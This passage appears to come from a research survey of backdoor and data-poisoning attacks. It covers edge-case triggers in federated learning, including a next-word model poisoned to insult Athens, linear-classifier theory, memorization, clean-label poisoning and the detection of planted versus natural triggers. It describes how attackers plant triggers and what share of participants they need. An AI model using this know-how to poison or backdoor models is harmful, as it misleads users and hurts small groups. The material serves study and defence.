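An input with low probability density is not necessarily a rare kind of input. Suppose an input consists of 784 independent numbers, each following the standard bell curve. A typical input then has about $e^{-392}$, or $10^{-170}$, times the density of the point at the centre. Inputs close to the centre almost never occur, even though the density is highest there.

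For testing, the useful quantity is the probability of the whole category. In terms of Kaneko's yes-or-no function $V$, which is 1 for triggered inputs, a better condition would be

$$\Pr[V(X)=1]\le p$$

If $V$ marks photographs of one airline's aircraft, $p$ is the share of inputs that show such an aircraft, and it determines how often a test set contains none. Whether these inputs count as rare still depends on how narrowly the category is defined. Aircraft are common in CIFAR-10, one airline's aircraft are rare, and the same airline's aircraft at sunset are rarer still.

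#### Rare or foreign?

Wang and colleagues exclude $p=0$ because inputs wholly outside the distribution are relatively easy to detect. Yet they call their examples edge cases because the original datasets contain none of them. They also describe the examples as "in-distribution", which makes sense only if the distribution is wider than the training set.

This is reasonable for Southwest Airlines aircraft, one of their examples. If one picture in 100,000 shows such an aircraft, a random collection of 60,000 has about a 55% chance of containing none, so their absence from CIFAR-10 does not imply that $p$ is zero. The Swedish handwritten sevens are a harder case. Priests wrote them in church records in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, while the training digits are American. More digits from the American source would never have included them, although a digit classifier could well be given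 them in use.

To support their claim that the Swedish digits were rare, Wang and colleagues estimated densities from the late activations of a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of American digits. The Swedish digits had much lower densities than ordinary MNIST test digits. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, one reviewer doubted that this established much and asked whether essentially any outside data, even CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, would pass the same test. The reviewer also called the construction of the set "loosely defined".

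The researchers conceded that photographs would work, but replied that the backdoor would have little practical use because people are unlikely to run a digit reader on photographs. This is a sensible answer, but it requires that someone would plausibly send the model such an input, and the definition does not include that condition.

The same reviewer asked how edge cases differ from semantic backdoors such as the striped cars. The researchers answered that a natural property need not be rare, since many photographs show aircraft against a blue sky. By that answer, edge cases are the rare semantic triggers. But the green cars used as a semantic trigger were already rare, at 30 of 60,000 images, so the two differ only in degree, and the definition sets no threshold for rarity.

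Another reviewer asked whether the real example sets were as rare as one of the paper's theorems assumes. The researchers cited the density comparison and the attack's success as evidence that they were. Using the attack's success as evidence of rarity is circular if rarity is also supposed to explain that success. An independent count of how often the inputs occur in use would avoid this problem, but neither the density comparison nor the attack results provide one.

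### Five attacks

Wang and colleagues tested their idea on five tasks, three with images and two with text. Each experiment began with a model already trained on the main task.

| Training data | Participants | Rare inputs | Answer the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | Southwest Airlines aircraft (245 photographs) | "truck" |
| EMNIST handwritten digits | 3,383 | Sevens from Swedish church records (a pool of 660 images) | "1" |
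| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated class, picked at random |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 | Positive tweets naming the film director Yorgos Lanthimos (320 tweets) | "negative" |
| Reddit posts | 80,000 | The openings of five sentences about Athens | An unflattering next word |

Wang and colleagues tested attackers with two levels of access. The weaker attacker replaces the data on a device but trains exactly as the server prescribes. The stronger attacker can send back any weights. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that changing data alone accomplished little, but Wang and colleagues report that it worked on all five tasks when the inputs were rare enough.

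Some tasks demand more of the model than others. The researchers set aside 49 of the 245 aircraft photographs and 120 of the 320 tweets, so they could test those two tasks on inputs the model had not seen in training. For Athens, they tested the model on the same sentences that the attacker had trained it on, including "Roads in Athens are terrible" and "Athens is not safe". The model could pass that test by memorising five sentences, which is much easier than learning to disparage Athens whenever the city comes up.

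The attacker's label in the Athens task is also not wrong in the ordinary sense. "Truck" is the wrong class for a photograph of an aircraft, but many words could reasonably follow "People in Athens are", and the attacker makes the model choose one of them, "rude". A developer looking for mistakes would have trouble calling that an error, since people do write such sentences.

### How few malicious participants are enough

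Wang and colleagues state that these backdoors form as long as 0.5% to 1% of participants are malicious, which is one or two people out of 200. Their most direct evidence is a test on the aircraft task, in which the server drew participants at random and between 0.5% and 5% of them were malicious. The backdoor formed more slowly when the malicious share was smaller, but it still formed if training went on long enough.

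In most of their other experiments, an attacker took part on a fixed schedule, once every ten rounds or, for ImageNet, once every four. To compare these schedules with the claim, suppose the server draws $m$ participants per round and a share $f$ of all participants is malicious. The expected number of attackers in a round is $mf$. A schedule of one attacker every $k$ rounds therefore corresponds to

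$$f=\frac{1}{mk}$$

This gives an attacker share of 1% for the aircraft and the tweets, which have ten participants per round. The share is 0.33% for the digits, which have 30 per round, or about 11 people out of 3,383. For ImageNet it is 2.5%, or 25 people out of 1,000. The ImageNet result therefore applies to an attacker with more than twice the share in the general claim.

A fixed schedule also removes the gaps that random selection produces. With two malicious participants among 200 and ten drawn per round, there is about a 5% chance that neither is drawn in a given stretch of 30 rounds. Honest training during such a gap can undo some of the attacker's work.

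The attack seems to need a much smaller share of participants than in the 2018 study, about 1% instead of 20%. Both figures are for CIFAR-10 and an attacker who changes only data. The rarity of the inputs may be the main reason, but the networks and triggers also differed, and Wang and colleagues generally ran the aircraft experiments for 500 rounds, whereas the earlier figure covers 100.

A small share can also mean many devices. One percent of a service with ten million phones is 100,000 phones. Breaking into that many would be difficult, but an attacker might register fake participants instead if the service lets anyone join.

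### Honest copies of the rare inputs weaken the backdoor

If rarity protects the backdoor, giving honest participants the same rare inputs with the right labels should weaken it. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing attackers who held all, half, or a tenth of the rare examples. When the attacker held half or a tenth, the researchers gave the remaining examples, correctly labelled, to about 2% and 5% of the honest participants, respectively.

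The attack became less effective on all five tasks as honest participants held more of the examples. For the Athens task, honest participants received the same sentence openings with favourable endings. One version spread 40,000 copies among 80,000 people, and another spread 72,000 among the same number. According to the researchers, local training on correct examples erases the backdoor. When an honest phone trains on a picture of a Southwest aircraft labelled "airplane", its update moves the joint model back towards the right answer for such pictures. If no honest phone has such a picture, the honest updates do not directly counteract the attack on those pictures.

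The attack was still relatively strong when the attacker held half of the pictures, wrongly labelled, and honest participants held the other half, correctly labelled. This surprised one of the reviewers, but the attack schedule probably explains part of it. In the aircraft task, the attacker took part in one round in ten, while the server drew any given honest participant in about one round in twenty. The wrongly labelled half therefore entered training about twice as often as the correctly labelled half. On the same schedule, when the attacker held a tenth of the pictures, correct labels outweighed wrong ones by about 4.5 to 1.

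The experiment supports Bagdasaryan and colleagues' guess about green cars better than the original evidence did, because it keeps the trigger the same and changes only which participants have it. It also suggests a defense that takes unusually little effort. A small number of correctly labelled pictures held by honest participants weakens the backdoor, and nobody has to identify the attacker. However, it is hard to know which rare inputs to collect, since the attacker can choose any of them.

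#### Larger networks accept the backdoor more easily

A network's size also affects how easily it learns the backdoor. Wang and colleagues made two versions of the network from the aircraft task, one with layers half as wide as the original and one with layers twice as wide, and the wider one learned the backdoor more easily. They found the same trend across four sizes of the network that classifies tweets.

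Researchers had expected larger networks to learn edge-case backdoors more easily, because large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels. A network with many adjustable weights can store "Southwest aircraft are trucks" as an exception and still classify other aircraft correctly. In a small network, each weight serves more purposes, so the exception is more likely to interfere with how the network classifies other aircraft.

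Shrinking the network is a poor defence, however, because the smaller versions were also less accurate on the main task. Each comparison was also within a single network design, so the results are good evidence that extra width helps the attacker when all else is equal, but they do not show that every large network is easier to backdoor than every small one.

### Who is harmed

Edge-case triggers harm the people who happen to send these rare natural inputs, often without their knowing that an attack has taken place. With a sticker trigger, by contrast, the attacker chooses which inputs the model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues expect edge-case failures to be infrequent but to fall disproportionately on small groups. Their examples of affected inputs are pictures of particular ethnic groups, language in unusual contexts, and handwriting uncommon in the United States.

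This kind of harm barely changes average accuracy, which can fall by no more than the group's share of all inputs. If a group sends 0.1% of inputs and the model's accuracy on them drops from 95% to zero, average accuracy falls by less than 0.1 percentage points. A developer would see the problem only by measuring accuracy on the group separately, which requires knowing that the group exists and having enough of its data to test on.

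An edge-case backdoor can harm people who don't use the model. A company that used the model to count favourable and unfavourable tweets about films would misjudge how Lanthimos's films were received, though he might never have used it. A person in Cretan costume may be misclassified in a photograph that a stranger uploads. In the Athens task, the model insults the city's residents, but its users are Reddit commenters who may live anywhere.

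Models also fail such groups without being attacked. Wang and colleagues cite reports of networks giving offensive labels to people from under-represented minorities because the training data contained too few examples. An edge-case attacker exploits the same shortage, and some server defences worsen the problem by rejecting updates from honest participants with unusual data.

### How the attack fared in later tests

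Other researchers have since adapted natural-looking triggers to systems with server defences. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) warn in *Beyond Corner Patches* that robustness claims can be too optimistic when the tests include only artificial patches. Tests of the original attack without any defence have given mixed results.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of trigger under the same rules. In the main comparison, 10% of the participants were malicious and the server selected participants at random. The attack began after normal training had finished and lasted 300 rounds. The researchers then continued honest training for another 300 rounds to see how long the backdoor survived. The results below are for plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters divided by writer.

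| Dataset and trigger | Average attack success, last 30 rounds of the attack | Highest attack success | Rounds above 50% after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| CIFAR-10, edge case | 46.6% | 50.5% | 0 |
| FEMNIST, patch | 65.2% | 67.9% | 48 |
| FEMNIST, edge case | 91.6% | 94.0% | 198 |

The edge-case attack was stronger and lasted longer than the patch on handwriting, but it was weaker on CIFAR-10, even though the malicious share was about ten times the 0.5% to 1% that Wang and colleagues said was sufficient. With ten of 100 participants drawn per round, an attacker took part about once per round on average, compared with once every ten rounds in the 2020 aircraft experiment. The two studies used different networks and training rules, so the comparison cannot show which change weakened the attack. It does show that 0.5% to 1% is not a general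 threshold.

Dao and colleagues conclude that the edge-case attack depends on the dataset but generally persists longer than a fixed patch. Their CIFAR-10 figures do not support the claim about persistence, since the patch lasted 263 rounds and the edge-case backdoor lasted zero. The zero is partly due to how they measure persistence. They count the rounds in which success stays above 50%, a level the edge-case attack barely reached. A backdoor that stayed at 45% for all 300 rounds would get the same score as one that vanished immediately.

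Dao and colleagues also explain the greater persistence differently from Wang and colleagues. Honest participants' data contains neither the attacker's patch nor Southwest aircraft, so absence from honest data cannot by itself explain why edge-case backdoors outlast patch backdoors. Dao and colleagues suggest that a patch backdoor relies on one memorised pattern, and that honest training works against it by continually strengthening the link between the rest of the picture and its correct label. They think rare natural inputs offer broader features that ordinary training disturbs less. This explanation fits the FEMNIST results, but they did not test it separately.

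They also describe edge-case triggers as rare or out-of-distribution samples, although the original definition excludes out-of-distribution samples by requiring $p>0$. Anyone comparing studies therefore has to check which inputs each one used, because "edge case" may mean an unusual aircraft in one study and data from a different source in another.

The most recent re-evaluation, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), criticises earlier studies, including the 2020 study by Wang and colleagues, for letting attackers choose which rounds they join. If a server draws 10% of participants at random each round, the chance of drawing a particular participant five rounds in a row is one in 100,000. The criticism applies to the fixed schedules in the 2020 study but not to its test with random selection.

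In their own experiments, 1% to 10% of the 100 participants were malicious, and participants differed in their data, computing power and connections. They ran six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data. They averaged each attack's success over the last tenth of training, because an unstable attack can happen to score well on a single final measurement. Under idealised conditions, several attacks succeeded almost perfectly on many datasets. Under the more realistic conditions, results varied much more between datasets, and a larger share of malicious participants did not always make an attack stronger.

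Chen and colleagues found the edge-case attack consistently effective on Texas100, a collection of hospital records, with a comparatively small loss of clean accuracy. Three other attacks had much lower success at every malicious share. One of them, introduced by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in 2018, depends on attackers enlarging their updates, which Chen and colleagues' rules do not allow. That restriction may explain the attack's weak result better than the choice of trigger does.

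## How the attacker's label becomes attached to the trigger

Ordinary training is enough to attach the attacker's label to the trigger, because the total loss it reduces counts poisoned examples in the same way as clean ones. Gu and colleagues write the search for the best weights $\Theta$ as

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Here $F_\Theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for training input $x_i$, $z_i$ is the recorded label and $n$ is the number of examples.

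A common loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. Suppose the training set contains a horse with a red square, labelled "dog", and early in training the network gives "dog" a probability of 1%. The loss on that picture is 4.6. If the network gives "horse" a probability of 99% for a correctly labelled horse, the loss is 0.01, so the poisoned picture adds as much to the total loss as about 460 such horses. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) points out that the usual training algorithm also makes larger adjustments for inputs that the network gets wrong.

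The network can fit the poisoned picture by associating the red square with "dog". This does not raise the loss on the clean pictures, because none of them contains the square. Associating horses with "dog" would also fit the poisoned picture, but it would raise the loss on every correctly labelled horse.

### A linear example

Manoj and Blum prove that this works for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and check whether the total is positive. Take their spam filter, with some made-up numbers. Let $x_1$ be a score based on an email's words, between −3 and −1 for spam and between 1 and 3 for legitimate mail. Let $x_2$ be 1 if the email contains a certain unusual character and 0 if it does not. The filter computes

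$$f(x) = x_1 + w\,x_2$$

and lets the email through if the result is positive. No clean email contains the character, so $x_2 = 0$ and $f(x) = x_1$ whatever the value of $w$. The clean data therefore give the training algorithm no information about $w$.

The attacker now adds spam that contains the character and has the label "not spam". By these labels, the filter gets every added example wrong when $w = 0$ and every one right when $w$ is above 3. The proof sets the weight to twice the largest clean score, which is 6 here, so even the most obvious spam gets $-3 + 6 = 3$ and passes. The filter's answers on clean mail do not change.

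In the general version, the clean data lie in an $s$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, with $s < d$, and the patch adds a vector perpendicular to that subspace. Manoj and Blum assume that the training algorithm picks a classifier with the fewest training errors. Given enough clean and poisoned examples, such a classifier also usually labels new clean inputs correctly and gives new triggered inputs the attacker's label. The number of poisoned examples needed does not grow with the amount of clean data, so they can be a very small share of the training set, as they were in the patch experiments on CIFAR-10.

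The bright pixel in the BadNets digit experiment lay along a direction in which the clean data did not vary, since that corner was dark in every clean image. In colour photographs every pixel varies, but a trigger can still work. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analysed linear models whose clean data vary in every direction and found that the attack worked best along the direction of least variation. They found the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10.

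Flynn and colleagues also found that training with a stronger trigger can weaken the attack. Suppose the poisoned emails contained ten copies of the character, so $x_2 = 10$. A weight of 0.6 would then be enough to fit them. But a spam email with a single copy would score $-3 + 0.6 = -2.4$, and the filter would still block it.

A stricter training rule can expose the poisoning. Suppose the rule requires every legitimate email to score at least 1 and every spam email at most −1, and limits the length of the weight vector $(w_1, w_2)$ to 1. The weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$ just satisfy this rule on the clean data. If a poisoned email's words score −1, the added character would have to raise the score by 2 to reach +1, but it can change the score by at most 1. No permitted weights fit all the examples, so the developer knows that something is wrong. Manoj and Blum prove a general version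 of this for patches no larger than the gap between the clean data and the boundary. In practice, ordinary labelling mistakes would cause the same failure, and the developer would have to know beforehand that clean data leave such a gap.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum generalise the example with a quantity they call memorization capacity. It counts how many extra groups of inputs a family of classifiers can label in any way at all while still giving the right answers on clean data. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the family, $h^*$ the correct classifier and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of clean inputs. The capacity is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ separate groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

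$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)] = 1$$

In the spam example, the emails containing the unusual character are one such group. A weight of 6 lets them all through and a weight of −6 blocks them all, so the capacity is at least 1.

The capacity here counts only groups that the attacker's patches can produce. If it is at least 1, a successful backdoor attack exists. If it is zero, no attack can meet Manoj and Blum's conditions for success. A capacity of $k$ lets an attacker plant $k$ triggers at once, each with its own label. For linear classifiers, the capacity is at least $d - s$. For example, if 100 of the 784 pixels in a digit image were black in every clean picture, the capacity would be at least 100.

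The capacity can also be zero. If clean data fill a solid region with no dents or gaps, and triggered inputs stay inside that region, tilting a linear boundary always changes the predictions for some clean inputs. More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even when the data leave no gaps. Suppose inputs are points on a line, the correct label switches 4 times along it, and the classifier can switch up to 10 times. Each exception uses two switches, one to leave the surrounding label and one to return, so the six spare switches allow at least three exceptions.

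The theory therefore predicts that more flexible models are easier to backdoor, which agrees with the effect of network width in the edge-case experiments. On a two-dimensional toy problem, *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) also found that a classifier's complexity affected how quickly it learned backdoored examples. But for deep networks, the capacity is only a rough guide. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that the kind of argument behind their guarantees does not explain why neural networks do well on new data.

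A network's ability to learn its own features also seems to make fainter triggers effective. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear classifier with a single neuron that can adapt to the training data. The linear classifier responds only to the average shift that the trigger causes, while the neuron can learn to detect the trigger itself, so a fainter trigger is enough. Experiments on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 gave the same ordering.

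The model also explains why overall accuracy barely changes. It has two equally common classes, and a small amount of poisoning moves the classifier's margins on them by opposite amounts, so to a first approximation one class gains the accuracy that the other loses. The remaining change in overall accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so halving the share cuts that change to a quarter. Accuracy within each class changes more, which is another reason to check classes separately.

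### Three label schemes

The attacker also has to decide which label each triggered input should receive. Researchers mainly use three schemes.

| Scheme | Example | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every triggered input to one label | Any image with a small symbol becomes "stop" | The trigger alone |
| One class to another | A stop sign with a sticker becomes "speed limit" | The trigger and whether the input belongs to the chosen class |
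| Each class to the next | With a bright pixel, a 3 becomes a 4 and a 4 becomes a 5 | The trigger and the input's exact class |

Abbasi and colleagues describe the single-label scheme as typical of image classification. It is also the easiest to learn, because the network can ignore everything except the trigger. In the strict form of the one-class scheme, which Abad and colleagues list as a separate type, the trigger has no effect on other classes, so a warning sign with the same sticker would still be classified as a warning sign.

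The spam filter shows why sending each class to the next is harder. With only two classes, the trigger would have to turn spam into "not spam" and legitimate mail into "spam". The trigger adds the same $w$ to every score, so legitimate mail at 3 still scores higher than spam at −3, and no value of $w$ can make the spam positive and the legitimate mail negative. A linear filter of this kind cannot learn the scheme, although the BadNets digit network did.

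The scheme also affects how to read the attack success rate. The 2026 study *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* measured how often a model trained on correct labels gives triggered images the target label by ordinary error. The rate was 0.1% for trucks classified as deer and 6.1% for dogs classified as cats. A 10% attack success rate would therefore be clear evidence of a backdoor for trucks and deer, but for dogs and cats it would be only about four points above the ordinary error rate.

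### A shared mark or an exception

In a patch attack with a single target label, the poisoned pictures might show a horse, a truck and a frog, all labelled "dog" and with only the patch in common. Hooves, wheels and green skin also appear in many clean pictures with other labels, so only the patch predicts "dog" in the poisoned pictures without causing errors on the clean ones.

An edge-case attack relabels a whole natural subgroup. The Southwest aircraft that Wang and colleagues labelled "truck" have wings and a fuselage, like the aircraft in CIFAR-10's 5,000 training pictures labelled "airplane". To fit both sets, the network must learn an exception for one airline's colours and markings. Blue paint and wings each occur in clean pictures, and only the combination is rare, so the network may need more than a single weight along an unused direction to fit the exception.

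The contrast is weaker when a patch attack changes one class to another. Stop signs with stickers are also a subgroup of a larger class, so the network again has to learn an exception. The exception is still easier to learn with a sticker, because the sticker never appears in the clean data.

Memorization capacity covers only patch triggers. Its definition requires the backdoored classifier to agree with the correct one on clean inputs with probability 1, so triggered inputs must have probability zero among clean inputs. Edge-case triggers occur naturally, so each one the model misclassifies is an error on clean data. To cover them, the definition would have to allow a small rate of disagreement.

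### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

A network that could not learn exceptions would resist edge-case backdoors, but Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that it would also be less accurate on clean data.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen close up, among leaves or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a training set of $n$ examples contains many that appear only once. Suppose one of these makes up $1/n$ of all inputs. If the model learns the label of its single example, it will probably also be right about the rest of that subpopulation, which lowers its error by roughly $1/n$. Another single example may be of a kind that almost never recurs, so learning its label barely lowers the error. The training algorithm cannot distinguish the two from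 one example each, so it has to learn both to benefit from the useful one.

These small gains add up. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common subpopulation is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and an algorithm that fails to learn these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

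To make "memorise" precise, Feldman compares models trained with and without an example. For a training algorithm $A$ and a training set $S$, the memorization score of example $i$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example. If models get a picture right 95% of the time when it is in the training set and 20% of the time when it is not, the score is 0.75.

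Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random subsets of standard image collections. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had an estimated score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. That difference is modest, but stronger support comes from 1,298 test images for which a single memorised training picture greatly changed the chance of a correct answer. In most of these pairs, the two pictures looked clearly alike.

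Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that used less compute by retraining only the last layer, but it failed to find memorized examples. They conclude that most memorization happens in earlier layers. This may help explain why patches often failed in experiments that retrained little more than the last layer.

In a more recent test, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) directly suppressed memorization in a vision transformer trained on a version of ImageNet with many rare classes. The model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training pictures, and results for the larger classes were mixed. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare features can also help a model handle new combinations of them. But according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the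 Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far Feldman's theory extends to more typical datasets.

An edge-case attacker exploits the same tendency to learn rare examples. If every Southwest aircraft in the training data is labelled "truck", a network that readily learns rare, correctly labelled examples will learn these too. Feldman's argument also explains why adding correctly labelled copies helps. When a subpopulation has many correct examples, the algorithm can infer the right label from them, and memorising a wrong one only reduces accuracy.

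Feldman's theory does not fit the attack exactly, because it assumes that an example's recorded label is more likely to be right than any other label, and an attacker violates that assumption. The memorization score can also miss the attack. Wang and colleagues had 196 aircraft pictures for training, and if one is removed, the network still learns to answer "truck" from the other 195. Each picture could therefore have a score near zero even though the network learned the wrong answer entirely from the group.

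Manoj and Blum point out that they use "memorization" differently from Feldman. They mean the capacity a model has left over after learning the real task, while Feldman means memorization that is part of learning that task well. In principle, then, a developer could remove the spare capacity that patches use without losing accuracy, but removing the ability to learn rare exceptions would hurt honest users with unusual inputs.

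### Wrong labels and plausible labels

Dirty-label poisoning leaves visible mistakes in the training data. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the target label is "bird", and a reviewer would find pictures labelled "bird" that clearly don't show birds, each with a black-and-white pattern in the corner.

The reviewer first has to come across the mislabeled pictures. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 pictures known to be clean. They ranked the training set by this classifier's loss, which should be high for a picture with the wrong label. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would include fewer than one on average. Those 20 would probably alert a careful reviewer, but about 80 poisoned pictures would remain if the reviewer stopped there.

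In clean-label poisoning, the reviewer sees birds labelled "bird", but simply adding the trigger to correctly labelled pictures does not work well. Even when Turner and colleagues added it to a quarter of the target class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can already recognise the birds by their own features, so learning the pattern does little to reduce its training error. Likewise, if the emails containing the unusual character are legitimate and labelled "not spam", the spam filter already classifies them correctly with a weight of zero on that character.

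Turner and colleagues got around this by slightly altering the pictures so that they were harder for a network to classify but still looked right to a person. During training, the network's loss on these pictures was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, so the network was relying heavily on the trigger. When they poisoned every picture in the target class, the network relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified the whole class without it, which an ordinary accuracy test would catch.

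Keeping the labels plausible lowers the attack's success rate. Turner and colleagues found that with 75 poisoned pictures, the dirty-label attack was very successful, while their clean-label attack exceeded 50% success for only half of the classes. Altering the pictures more raised the success rate but made the labels less believable. *NT-ML* (2025) also describes clean-label attacks as stealthier but less successful, and Abbasi and colleagues note that these attacks usually take more elaborate preparation.

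There is less evidence that the attack is hard to notice than that it works. Turner and colleagues inspected the altered pictures themselves and judged all the labels they checked to be plausible. They did not report a test with independent reviewers, who might have noticed the same pattern recurring across pictures even if every label was correct.

Edge-case poisoning of images is normally dirty-label. A reviewer would find an unedited photograph of a Southwest aircraft labelled "truck", which could pass for an ordinary mistake. The attacker cannot remove this clue just by labelling the photograph "airplane", because that would teach the network the right answer.

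## Whether a trigger can be told apart from an ordinary feature

A reviewer who finds a Southwest aircraft labelled "truck" can see that the label is wrong. Khaddaj and colleagues made a poisoned version of ImageNet in which every label is correct. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures and kept the label "cat". When they then added hats to pictures of other things, the model's most common answer was "cat". Some cats do wear hats, so without a wrong label to find, it is unclear what a detection method should look for. The researchers conclude that detection has no well-defined goal until the defender makes some further assumption.

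### The argument

The argument starts by defining a feature broadly, as any function $\phi$ that maps an input to 1 or 0. For example, a function could map pictures that contain cat ears to 1 and all others to 0. A trigger such as the red square fits this definition. It predicts "dog" in the poisoned data much as whiskers predict "cat", and the model learns both associations in the same way.

Natural datasets contain many rare features that predict a label, so a defender cannot conclude that someone planted a feature just because it is rare and closely tied to one label.

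Statistical methods for finding planted data rely on knowing what honest data look like. In the standard problem, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data comes from a known distribution and an adversary chooses the remaining $\varepsilon$. If people's heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, a group of records at 260 cm is nine standard deviations from the mean and almost certainly false. Nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed, so a defender cannot calculate how many cats in hats an honest dataset should contain.

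Two developers could have identical pictures of cats in hats, one from a website where people dress up their cats and the other from an attacker who added the hats. Any detection algorithm that examines only the dataset gives both developers the same result, so it is wrong for one of them, however much computing power it uses. The developers need outside information, such as how often cats wear hats or where the files came from.

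This rules out a method that works for every dataset and trigger, but not a method for a particular kind of trigger. For example, a defender may reasonably assume that unaltered photographs never share the same nine black pixels in the same corner, and search for that pattern. The hat experiment is also not quite the ideal case, because Khaddaj and colleagues describe their edited pictures as only somewhat realistic, so a careful person might notice the pasting.

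### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

The hats are a backdoor by any reasonable definition. The researchers chose a trigger, altered the training data and got the behaviour they wanted.

ImageNet's "tennis ball" class consists largely of pictures with a small yellow ball in them. When Khaddaj and colleagues added a small yellow circle to pictures from other classes, a model trained on the unaltered dataset reliably classified them as "tennis ball". Anyone could use the circle to control this model, just as an attacker uses a red square.

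The 2019 paper that introduced ABS, a program that scans models for backdoors, gives deer antlers as an example of an ordinary feature that can act like a trigger. Adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures of other things makes models more likely to classify them as deer.

The ball and the antlers do differ from the red square as evidence. Antlers are good evidence that an animal is a deer, so a model that uses them has learned something true, but it gives them too much weight when the rest of the picture shows a frog. A red square is evidence for "dog", and a hat for "cat", only in the poisoned data. The correct label can also be less clear with natural features. A frog with antlers is still a frog, but a photograph of a dog beside a real tennis ball contains both objects, so a classifier that must choose one label is not entirely wrong to choose the ball.

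### Intent or effect

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor by its effect. An accurate model has a backdoor if a single fixed change makes it assign most inputs to a target label, even though people would still classify those inputs as before. The definition applies however the model came to behave this way, just as a security hole in ordinary software is dangerous whether or not a programmer left it there on purpose.

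Researchers searched 56 published models with no known tampering and found 315 triggers, including at least one in every model. On one ImageNet model, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, made the model output the target label for 93.8% of 50,000 validation images. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the answer for 90% of the test reviews. The researchers also built triggers using three models and tried them on others trained on the same images. Most worked more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the weakness comes largely from the dataset.

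However, the total of 315 depends on a generous test. Tao and colleagues could not easily measure whether people would still give the original answer, so they limited how much a trigger could change an input and accepted any trigger no larger than the planted kind it resembled. One kind replaces half of a picture with half of a picture from another class. It worked 99.95% of the time on CIFAR-10, which the researchers call unsurprising. A person shown such a picture might well change their answer too.

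They also found that one kind of planted trigger, a slight warping of the whole image, had no effective natural counterpart. The best natural versions worked only 31.5% of the time on average. A trigger's form can therefore still be evidence of tampering, even though no single form covers every attack.

Several of the same researchers had earlier argued that a trigger's origin matters. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean model that classified 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another small bird, when a patch resembling a junco's eye and beak was added. Any model that distinguishes these birds may have this weakness, so reporting it as an attack would be a false alarm. A user could keep such a model and allow for its mistakes, but Liu and colleagues think nobody should use a model with a planted backdoor.

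These false alarms are common. In one round of TrojAI, a US government competition for programs that detect backdoored models, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

EX-RAY tries to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones by comparing neurons. It finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between hummingbird and junco pictures, also swap the model's predictions. It then does the same for hummingbird pictures with and without the trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger consists of features that normally separate the birds, and EX-RAY classifies it as natural. On 552 clean models and 276 with planted patches, adding this check to ABS reduced false alarms from 218 to 19, but it also reduced correct detections from 254 to 198, so it misclassified some planted triggers as natural.

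EX-RAY does not refute Khaddaj and colleagues, because it uses extra information. It needs a few clean pictures of every class, and it assumes that planted triggers use different features from those that normally separate the classes.

When deciding whether a model is safe to use, a trigger's effect matters more than its origin, since an attacker can exploit a natural trigger as easily as a planted one. A developer can also reduce the danger without knowing the trigger's origin. When Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model using patches their scanner had found, the success rate of natural patches fell from 95% to 27%, and clean accuracy fell by two percentage points. Origin matters more when deciding whether to trust whoever supplied the model or data, because a planted trigger means that someone had access and may have changed other things too.

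### What detection methods assume

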